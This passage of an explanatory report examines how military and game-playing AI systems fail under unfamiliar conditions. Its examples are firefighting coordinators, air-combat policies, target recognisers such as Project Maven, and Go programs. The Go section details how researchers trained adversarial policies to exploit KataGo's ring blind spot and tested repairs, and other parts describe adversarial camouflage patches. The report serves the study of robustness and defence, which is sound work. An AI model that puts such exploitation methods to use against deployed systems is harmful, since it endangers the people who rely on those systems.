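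Training on both scenarios avoided the problem within the same budget. The joint coordinator matched each specialist in its own scenario and had the highest average in Salamis. Across the two training scenarios, it averaged 0.495, compared with 0.480 for the Pyrenees specialist and 0.429 for the Palisades specialist. Its regret was zero in both, meaning that none of the five policies tested did better, though an untested policy might.

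The order of training also mattered. When a coordinator trained on 75,000 fires in Palisades and then 75,000 in Pyrenees, its average over both fell to 0.467, below that of the Pyrenees specialist. It had probably forgotten part of what it learned in Palisades.

A coordinator can also be brittle within a single scenario. Çetinkaya and colleagues retrained the Pyrenees coordinator on fires that always started at the same point. It scored 0.927 on that fire but −0.069 when the starting point varied. The coordinator trained on varied fires scored 0.017 in the varied test. The team's earlier paper, *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2025), had reported a clear win over its baseline with two aircraft and a fixed starting point. The later test shows that a good score from a fixed starting point can be a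 poor guide to performance on other fires.

Changing the weather had a more mixed effect. With air 5 °C hotter, humidity ten percentage points lower and 20% more wind, the three coordinators' averages in Palisades fell from at least 0.943 to between 0.326 and 0.380. The baselines fell further, to 0.148 or less, so the coordinators kept their lead. Part of the fall must come from the fires being harder for any policy to handle, and part may come from tactics that no longer suit the conditions. Nobody trained a coordinator in the worse weather, so the two causes can't be separated.

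### The same policy in another aircraft

A new aircraft changes what an agent's commands do. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) tested this in a simulator for air combat beyond visual range. The policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and decides when to fire. A conventional flight controller, tuned to the type of aircraft, turns these choices into movements of the throttle and control surfaces. A command to turn left should therefore have much the same effect in any aircraft with a suitable controller.

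Sun and Tan trained one policy only on the F-16 and another on all five aircraft in the table. They then froze both policies and had them fight a scripted opponent 960 times in each aircraft. In a second round, every aircraft used the F-16's controller settings.

| Policy and controller | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 policy, matching controller | 52.81% | 47.40% | 22.00% | 80.11% | 32.47% |
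| F-16 policy, F-16 controller | 53.13% | 24.90% | 1.88% | 0.00% | 26.04% |
| Five-aircraft policy, matching controller | 65.85% | 52.92% | 33.54% | 77.08% | 47.08% |
| Five-aircraft policy, F-16 controller | 65.63% | 35.71% | 0.78% | 0.34% | 44.68% |

On the four aircraft it had never flown, the F-16 policy won 45.50% of its fights with matching controllers and 13.21% without them. A scripted policy averaged about 17% in the same aircraft, so the wrong controller made the learned policy worse than the script. The learned policy won 80% in the F-22, but the script also did best in that aircraft. Much of the difference probably comes from the aircraft, so the result does not show that the policy suited the F-22 better than the F-16.

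The transfer therefore depended heavily on engineers having already tuned a controller for each aircraft type. This design is sensible because it shields the learned policy from most of the differences between aircraft. But somebody has to know which aircraft the policy is flying, and a controller tuned for an intact aircraft may no longer suit one with a damaged wing.

Sun and Tan don't claim to have found a policy that works in any aircraft. They could recover only summary results from an older experiment, so nobody can examine the individual fights or see how much the result varies between training runs. With 960 fights in each cell, luck in the fights could shift a win rate by about three percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap. The bigger concern is that the win rates may not hold against another opponent, since this one followed a fixed script. The simulator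 also chose the policy's targets and weapons, simplified the radar and missiles, and modeled electronic warfare incompletely.

### What varied training buys

The usual fix is to vary the training conditions, as Lockheed's AlphaDogfight team planned to do with domain randomization. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the aim of this method as maximizing expected reward over a chosen distribution of simulator settings. Ordinary training also maximizes expected reward over *P_train*, but in domain randomization the designers deliberately spread *P_train* over many situations.

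Tobin, Fong and colleagues applied the idea to camera images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network on simulated objects with random, unrealistic surfaces, hoping that the real world would look like one more variation. The network located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, though it had never trained on a real image.

Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, found that drone-racing policies trained on a single track completed none of the unfamiliar tracks in their test. Each had in effect memorized one path. When the researchers added a gate directly on the path that one policy flew, the policy passed through the gate and then crashed. A policy trained on many tracks at once completed 69.8% of the unfamiliar tracks in simulation, and it flew a real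 drone around four tracks designed by people.

The choice of variations matters as well as their number. Green and colleagues generated tracks along smooth curves that a drone could fly. When they placed the gates at random instead, a score combining success and speed fell by about half. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that video game agents needed as many as 10,000 different levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. A military simulator with a handful of hand-built scenarios offers far less variety, although the number of levels needed for a game doesn't apply directly to combat.

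Training opponents need to vary too. The drones in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained against only the latest version of their opponent, and some failed or crashed when a target flew erratically or hovered. Hovering was unfamiliar to them, even though a hovering target sounds easier to catch. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), Li, Liu and Gao used a changing pool of up to 50 opponents in simulated missile fights. A version trained against opponents of fixed difficulty also had a high win rate. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that it had learned to beat those particular opponents. This is plausible, but they report no test of that version against unfamiliar opponents.

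### What it costs and what it can't cover

Even when varied training helps an agent generalize, it can reduce performance on particular tasks. Green and colleagues' general policy flew 14.52% slower on average than policies trained for each particular track. A policy that must be safe under many conditions tends to be cautious in all of them, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that this can spoil tasks that need speed and precision. This could seriously hurt a dogfighting agent that wins by aiming within one degree.

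Widening the range of training conditions can reduce an agent's errors up to a point and then increase them, so the best range has to be found by testing. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot's error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after training on a narrow range, 0.20 after a medium range and 0.27 after a wide range.

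Engineers can limit the drawbacks of randomizing a simulator by measuring the real system first and varying only what remains uncertain. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to do this. The known upper limit on the sim-to-real gap under uniform randomization grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidate simulators, so doubling the candidates raises the limit more than eightfold. The actual gap may be much smaller. But this approach needs data from the real system, which an air force can collect far more easily from its own aircraft than from an enemy's jammer.

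The method's success depends on the varied settings including the true one, according to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025). An agent may still cope outside those settings, as the joint firefighting coordinator did in Salamis, but this is not guaranteed. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) found in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* that the ability of agents trained on generated game levels to play levels made by people depended heavily on the generator's design.

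In BVR Sim, for example, the five-aircraft policy had trained on the F-22 and won 77.08% of its fights in it, but 0.34% when the F-22 used the F-16's controller settings. Its training had varied the aircraft, but presumably always with the right controller, so it had no practice with the wrong one. Similarly, adding landscapes to the firefighting simulator would not teach the coordinator what to do when an aircraft stops receiving orders, because every order arrives in that simulator.

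Another approach is to train a new agent for each mission. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that copies a unit's map, its task and the expected enemy into a simulator and trains agents there to suggest a plan. Its early tests involve squads of about ten soldiers. Small units often have only hours to plan, so Corbett sets a six-hour limit, using a computer that costs around $5,000. By comparison, Lockheed's dogfighting policies took up to a month to train.

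Starting from a general policy might save much of this time. When Green and colleagues trained theirs further on a single track, it needed on average less than a quarter as much training as a new policy, and it flew faster laps. But a new agent for each mission still trains against the enemy that the unit's leader expects. If the enemy has moved or brought a weapon that the simulator lacks, the agent will have spent its six hours training for a different situation from the one it meets.

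## Target recognition from too few examples

Most of the simulations described so far gave the agent the identities of the objects around it. A real agent often depends on a recogniser to identify objects, and a recogniser can fail on a familiar target when the view changes.

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target recogniser, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The recogniser first received sensor data on one surface-to-surface missile, viewed at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the recogniser was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate was 90%. He blamed the training data.

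This is a general's spoken summary of a test that doesn't give the number of images or define a right answer. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so we can't tell from his account which change reduced accuracy most. Military Times later wrote that the recogniser scored 25% in "real conditions", but Simpson had described only a different sensor and a new view. A test from 2021 is also poor evidence about today's recognisers, though it is still a clear example of high confidence combined with low accuracy.

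### What happens when confidence is too high

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose Simpson's recogniser assigned 90% confidence to each of 100 detections. If it were well calibrated, about 90 of them would be right. At the accuracy he gave, 25 would be right.

A recogniser can be inaccurate and still be well calibrated. If this one had reported 25% confidence, its users would have known to check every detection. But the same network usually produces both the label and the confidence, and both are trained only on the images in the training set. Nothing in that training makes the confidence fall when the missile appears from a new angle. Many recognisers also have to divide their confidence among a fixed list of labels, even when none of them fits the object.

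An agent that acts on this number will make bad decisions even if its decision rule is sound. Suppose that destroying a real missile launcher is worth 1 point and striking anything else costs 2. If *p* is the probability that the label is right, a strike is worth on average:

*p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2*

This is positive when *p* is above two thirds. At the stated 90%, the calculated value of each strike is 0.7 points, so the agent attacks all 100 detections for a predicted gain of 70 points. It actually loses 125 points, because it hits 25 launchers and 75 other things.

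After this error, the agent may record the launcher as destroyed, stop searching for it and send aircraft past the real one. A second look may not help, because if both looks come from the same unfamiliar angle, the recogniser will probably make the same mistake twice. An agent that starts with even odds and treats two looks at 90% confidence as independent will still calculate odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99%. Sending only the doubtful detections to a person wouldn't catch these errors either, since the recogniser reports high confidence in them.

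### How accurate Project Maven has been

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and later extended it to satellite images. Its recognisers have been used more in real wars than the one Simpson described, but public figures on their accuracy come from journalists and officials and vary widely.

The first version of Project Maven identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East, according to a report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project.

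Both could be true even if the place were the same, because a recogniser can miss real objects and also report ones that aren't there. If images contain 100 tanks and the recogniser finds 60 of them but also labels 90 rocks as tanks, it has found 60% of the tanks, but 60% of its detections are wrong. When a report gives only "accuracy", it is often unclear which of these was measured.

In the best-known comparison with people, reported by York (2024) in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* also gives the 60% and 84%, but both articles took their figures from Bloomberg, so they don't confirm each other. Neither gives the soldiers' score in snow. Snow may make tanks harder for people to identify too, so part of Maven's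 drop could come from harder images rather than unfamiliar ones.

Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers struggled to measure its accuracy, partly because they had no human baseline. This is hard to reconcile with the 84% figure for soldiers, unless somebody measured their accuracy later.

She also said that Maven became less accurate in new places. Much of its early training video showed the Middle East. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, it fell to between 10% and 30%. The recognisers failed to pick out objects in snow. They also couldn't tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were useless for judging whether a strike had worked.

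The Americans responded by collecting satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and having the recognisers' suppliers retrain them. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that some of this retraining happened overnight. The scores began to recover, and Kraus writes that by May 2022, about three months into the war, an American army corps was frequently using Maven to help it pass possible targets to Ukraine. On its busiest day it passed on 267. That number is a poor measure of the recognisers' accuracy, because people reviewed the detections and Maven also drew on other kinds of intelligence. But it shows that a system whose recognisers had failed badly at first could become useful within one war.

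The repair depended on satellite photographs of a long column of enemy tanks. An enemy who hides his vehicles provides fewer examples. Until enough images arrive, the commander has only a recogniser trained for somewhere else. This is likely to happen in the opening days of a war, when speed matters most.

Since 2023 the Pentagon has tried to prepare for a conflict with China by collecting images of Chinese ships. Manson reports that the resulting recogniser identified a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration, but that accuracy remains disappointing despite the enormous amount of data. One successful demonstration can't show how often the recogniser would mistake another ship for a destroyer.

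Maven's use has grown much faster than public knowledge of its accuracy. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the wider targeting system built around it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. No one can work out from the older accuracy figures how many of those targets were wrong. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's accuracy as high. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has since created formal evaluation criteria and accredited two recognition models, one of them in Maven. Such an evaluation is most useful to a commander if it gives separate scores for snow, forest and desert, because an average over all three depends on how many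 images of each the testers used.

### Anecdotes in both directions

Some of the evidence about recognisers is anecdotal. Manson recalls in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that Maven's developers started with models trained to recognise things such as wedding cakes and bridal veils. The early versions mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus. She explains in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that they also examined each video frame separately, so a detection could vanish and reappear several times a second. Operators found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software.

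In other anecdotes, the machine did better than people. During a raid in Somalia, Maven detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human analyst had seen. On another occasion, it quickly detected a farmer walking through an area the United States was about to strike. The human analysts took about 40 seconds to notice him, but still in time to call off the strike. These cases suggest that people and recognisers make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both. They don't show how often either is right, because people are more likely to retell unusual cases, such as the farmer or the flying school bus, than ordinary detections.

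Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts a story from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which Scharre heard from Phil Root, a DARPA official. DARPA was developing a robot to detect people approaching a squad. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, DARPA challenged eight Marines to reach the robot and touch it without being detected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of himself.

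Bad luck is unlikely to explain the misses. Even if each pair counts as a single attempt, leaving six attempts, a detector that caught half of all attempts would have only a 1 in 64 chance of missing all six. But the result applies only to approaches that the Marines chose in order to fool the robot. If these Marines had also provided the training data, they knew what the data contained, which an enemy seldom would. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test didn't represent what AI could do by 2023.

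A human guard would probably have investigated a moving box because boxes don't normally move by themselves. The detector had learned what a walking person looks like, which was enough for six days because everyone in front of it was walking. Like the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level, it had learned something that matched the intended task only in training.

### Newer tests on aerial and sonar images

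Civilian researchers have tested recognisers under more controlled conditions. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that the detector Cascade R-CNN performs 50% worse on a set of drone images than on two sets of ground-level photographs. The comparison uses AP50, a score that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The survey attributes the drop to the camera's height and characteristics. People look tiny from high up, so some of this loss would remain even after training on drone images.

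Weather is easier to study in a simulator, where researchers can change the weather without changing anything else. In Ukraine, the snow, the terrain and the type of target all changed together. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather, six accompanying detectors, and test sets that mix the conditions. But simulated snow may lack whatever makes real snow difficult for detectors.

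*Language-guided Learning for Object Detection Tackling Multiple Variations in Aerial Images* (2025) uses real drone images and scores detectors separately in nine conditions, including fog, night, three ranges of altitude and three viewing angles. Separate scoring is sensible because a detector with a good daytime average can still fail in fog. In one image taken in severe fog, an ordinary detector failed to pick out the objects properly, while the paper's own method found more of them, though a single image is only an illustration.

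An enemy can also design camouflage against a recogniser. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) studies adversarial patches, patterns that a computer has optimised to make a detector fail. A patch that works in a digital image may stop working once it is printed, because changes in light, distance and angle can make it less effective, just as they can make a recogniser less accurate.

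Target recognition can also fail because the sensor data are poor. Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, a dissertation on military AI, reports that recognisers for sonar images failed for this reason. In such cases, a better sensor may help more than more varied training.

### Testing the repairs

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that brittleness results when training data contain too many images of one type and too few from other angles, distances or conditions. More varied images would help, but Chinese and Russian missiles are hard to photograph from every side. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead images and almost no others, because other views weren't useful to them when they collected the images.

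Training on a broader range of conditions may also reduce performance in the most common one. If a military can afford to label only a fixed number of images, covering more conditions leaves fewer images for each. Green and colleagues' general racing policy similarly flew more slowly than the specialist policies. Labelling is expensive. Manson told The Wire China that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. A narrow recogniser may be better for a fixed camera pointed at one scene, but it's risky for an aircraft that may approach from any direction.

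**Synthetic images** can partly make up for missing training examples. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make labelled aerial pictures that resembled a new region, then trained vehicle detectors on them. AP50 improved by 4–23% compared with training only on the original region. The wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the regions. The method also requires information about what the new region looks like, so it would help more with a foreign landscape than with a weapon that nobody has photographed.

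More sensors help when they fail for different reasons. Maven uses radar and infrared to see through cloud that blocks an ordinary camera. On small uncrewed boats with a single camera, seawater on the lens can interrupt the tracking of a ship. A second camera's lens might stay dry, but if both cameras feed a recogniser that was never trained on a particular type of ship, it will probably make the same mistake with both images.

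**Detecting unfamiliar inputs** means checking whether new images differ from the training data before trusting the model's labels. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares methods for this, using a search-and-rescue drone as its example. It measures how fast they run and how well they detect a change, because a drone has little onboard computing power and may need an answer quickly.

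Warnings from these checks are much more reliable when unfamiliar images are common. Suppose a check flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. If 20 images out of 1,000 are unfamiliar, it flags 18 of them along with 49 familiar ones, so nearly three quarters of its warnings are false. If 500 are unfamiliar, it flags 450 of them and only 25 familiar ones.

After a warning, the recogniser can abstain, meaning it gives no label. In the example of 100 detections at 90% confidence, abstaining only below 80% would have prevented none of the errors, so a poorly calibrated recogniser needs a separate check. If a recogniser trained on desert images is used in a snowy country, a good check will make it abstain on almost every image. It will then make few false identifications, but people will have to find the tanks themselves until someone retrains it.

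## Go programs beaten by strategies they had not met

Go is a good test of whether an agent stronger than any human can also handle unfamiliar strategies, because it removes most of the difficulties that real sensors and aircraft create. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program competes at exactly the game it practised, so there is no sim-to-real gap. The best programs are also far stronger than any person. If one of them still loses to an unfamiliar strategy, the cause can't be a bad sensor, a crude simulator or a general lack of skill.

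In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo, created by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it in 2022. Like the AlphaDogfight agents, it trained by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches, playing out possible continuations and evaluating them. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines. It plays like a weak professional without search, but is better than any human with more than about 128 visits per move.

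### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. A policy that makes a particular opponent lose, but may be useless against others, is called an adversarial policy.

The researchers froze KataGo's policy and trained an attacker with a much smaller network by having it play about a million games against KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see its weights. The attacker began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest version, the researchers gradually increased how much KataGo searched. Training the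 attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

An earlier attacker had exploited a simpler fault by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a handwritten rule that forbade most passes. The rule created a new weakness, because in some positions passing is the only safe move, and another attacker learned to set up those positions.

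The main attacker trained against KataGo with this rule in place, but it also beat KataGo without the rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so chance could shift them by more than ten percentage points either way. Search clearly helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo had gone wrong at a million visits and found that it still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion.

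### How weak play wins

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, analysed a typical game. The attacker opened with poor moves, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. On move 20, the attacker began to build a small group that any good player would consider lost. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74, the attacker slowly surrounded the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that someone with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

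In most such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. As with the missile recogniser, there was no useful warning of the error.

The attacker plays poorly against people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it twice, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked as a novice. As in rock-paper-scissors, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and most amateurs beat the attacker.

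Pelrine learned the strategy from records of the attacker's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine is a strong amateur, however. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, compares his rank to that of an international master in chess. He also needed enough skill to hold part of the board while he prepared the trap, so that capturing the ring would win the game.

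### An assumption that self-play never tested

Most groups in Go branch like a tree, and few loop back on themselves to form a ring. Wu suggested that programs like KataGo are bad at judging whether such a ring is safe. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing one or two stones to break the ring without changing the best move, the safety of any group or which player was ahead. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently, so the ring itself must cause much of the error. KataGo's network seems to have learned a way of judging groups that works for ordinary shapes but fails for rings, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right, which worked until the coin was moved.

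Self-play can leave such a gap because both sides use the same network and choose moves that it rates highly, so they practise only on positions that those moves produce. Rings are rare among these positions. When one does form and is in danger, both sides misjudge it as safe, so its owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't capture it. The ring survives, which appears to confirm the wrong judgment.

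This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has traced it through KataGo's training games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues similarly suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

The firefighting simulator's designers chose how often each situation occurred in training, but in self-play the frequency depends on the policy's own style. A position the policy avoids has almost no effect on its training, however badly the policy would play it.

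A rating has the same limitation. Suppose endangered rings occur in one of every 10,000 ordinary games and a program loses all of those games. Repairing the fault would raise its win rate by 0.01 percentage points, which would take tens of millions of games to measure. But an opponent who can produce a ring in almost every game would win almost every game. The rating is accurate, but only for the kinds of positions that arise in rated games.

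Idealized versions of self-play provably approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game like Go, no opponent could exploit an equilibrium strategy. KataGo is still far from playing one, even though it beats every human who plays normally.

Self-play may not be the whole cause either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a conventional Go network without self-play, on a million games between strong human players. In positions from 24 recorded attacks, they put the probability of a successful attack on this network at 70.44%. Rings are presumably rare in human games too. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports similar errors with another rare pattern, in which a player gives up several stones to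 capture the stones that took them, and suggests that this pattern may be too uncommon in the training data.

### Attempts at repair

Adversarial training adds examples of an attack to the defender's training. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from hand-picked ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

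Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was Wu's, which by then had been running for a year or more. The second alternated for nine rounds between training the defender against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved defender. The third was a new Go program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why KataGo misjudges a large ring, whereas a transformer can directly relate any point on the board to any other.

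The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the computing used to train the defender.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker wins | Attacker's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
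| | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, last-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Ring, last-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, apparently to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received a list of the moves the rule forbade. Pelrine repeated the attack by hand against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo searches more before each move, the attack requires a precision that people find hard to learn, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

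All the other successful attacks used rings. The new rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a human defender. The defended programs had learned to handle the rings they trained on, without learning a general rule that also covered the new ones.

The arms race also made the program worse at ordinary Go. The original KataGo won 66% of its games against the version that had gone through all nine rounds, when both used 4,096 visits.

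The transformer's result is strong evidence that convolution is not the only cause. The large share of computing in the table is somewhat misleading, because the program had trained only briefly and its attacker started from the original attacker. The attacker's extra training still took less computing than the program's own. Ju and colleagues had more success by mixing the two types of network, which cut the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they tested this only on recorded attacks, without training a new attacker against the mixed network, and Wu's repair had also worked well against the old attacker.

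All of these defences helped to some extent. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker had beaten the unprotected KataGo in 97% of games, and no new attacker in the table did as well against a protected version. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little computing. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if researchers can find attacks using less computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one possible tool, MADRID, which searches, without training an attacker, for settings in which an agent plays badly.

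Another approach is to practise against a varied population of opponents, as Heron did with its league of dogfighting agents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in a two-player game. League training and PSRO, a related method that keeps adding agents trained to beat the existing ones, generally made policies harder to exploit than training without a learning opponent. But every policy, once frozen, eventually lost more than half its games to a new attacker trained against it.

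*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of the card game Legends of Code and Magic, also found that agents of similar strength can differ in robustness. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against a trained attacker, although the study trained only one attacker per defence. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an adversary who removes some of an agent's possible actions. In poker and other games, agents trained by self-play did much worse when the adversary chose which actions to remove than when actions disappeared at random, and further training did not restore their performance. Losing actions in this way is more like losing a radio or a weapon during a fight than meeting an unfamiliar tactic.

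### From Go to war

The argument for taking these results seriously in war is that enemies study the systems they face. Many people, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these faults before. A military agent could likewise succeed in exercises for years without anyone discovering its worst weakness. Several systems can also share a weakness. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, another strong Go program, with the strategy he had learned from games against KataGo, and other people have since beaten several more programs with it. An enemy who can't buy a particular agent might therefore find a weakness in it by studying another that is for sale.

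A real enemy seldom has the access these attackers had. They could play the frozen program without limit, lose hundreds of thousands of games without consequence and query its network about any position. An air force that meets an agent in a few dozen fights learns far less, and it loses an aircraft with each defeat. The trained attacker was also much weaker without this access, winning only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained on. Pelrine did better against unfamiliar programs, but only after the trained attacker had found the strategy. Access therefore seems to matter more for finding a weakness than for using it, so an enemy who captures a drone with its software intact, or steals a copy, may need access only once.

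Combat also differs from Go in ways that could help either side. The ring attack takes well over a hundred moves to prepare and relies on KataGo responding as expected. In air combat, gusts, sensor errors and chance would probably spoil many plans of that length. But a pilot can do far more than place a stone or pass, and the agent he faces can't see everything he does. Tseng and colleagues argue that it should be unusually easy to make an agent robust in Go, because the program is so strong and its opponent's options are so limited. The faults found in Go programs are therefore a good reason to expect exploitable faults in military agents too, though they are little help in estimating how often an enemy could find one in time.

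The developers of a military agent have unlimited access to it, so they can train attackers against it before an enemy can. But one failed attack is weak evidence that the agent is safe. After the nine-round arms race, the separate attacker won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, while the last-round attacker won 59% against the same program at the same setting.

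## Card and kitchen games with unfamiliar partners

A Go program can beat most opponents without predicting their moves well, because an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes winning easier. But in a cooperative game, a partner who does something unexpected can spoil the result for both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the human's best reply, which would leave the agent with 3 points, and gets 7 when the human replies badly. In the cooperative game, the agent expects the human to choose the best option, which would earn them 8 points. The human chooses the other option and they earn 1, the worst possible result.

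An agent trained by self-play has only played with copies of itself, so it can come to depend on conventions that a new partner doesn't share. Cooperating with a new partner without practising together first is called zero-shot coordination. Researchers often test it by cross-play, training agents separately, then pairing them and measuring how far the score falls.

### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game for two strangers who can't talk to each other. Each chooses one of ten levers. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they both choose the same lever.

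Two copies of an agent that practise together soon settle at random on one of the nine levers worth 1 point. A stranger trained in the same way also settles on one of the nine, so the two match one time in nine and score 0.11 points on average. If both had chosen the lever worth 0.9, they would have scored 0.9 every time. They can both find that lever without agreeing in advance because it is the only one of its kind, and it would still be the better choice if it were worth only 0.2. Self-play trains agents away from it because two copies score 0.1 points less with it than with a 1-point lever.

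The 0.9 lever is safe only with a partner who reasons the same way. Suppose both players choose it with probability *q* and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. Their average reward is:

*0.9q² + (1 − q)² / 9*

This is 0.9 when *q* is 1 but only about 0.25 when *q* is one half. A partner trained by ordinary self-play never chooses the 0.9 lever, so choosing it with that partner earns nothing.

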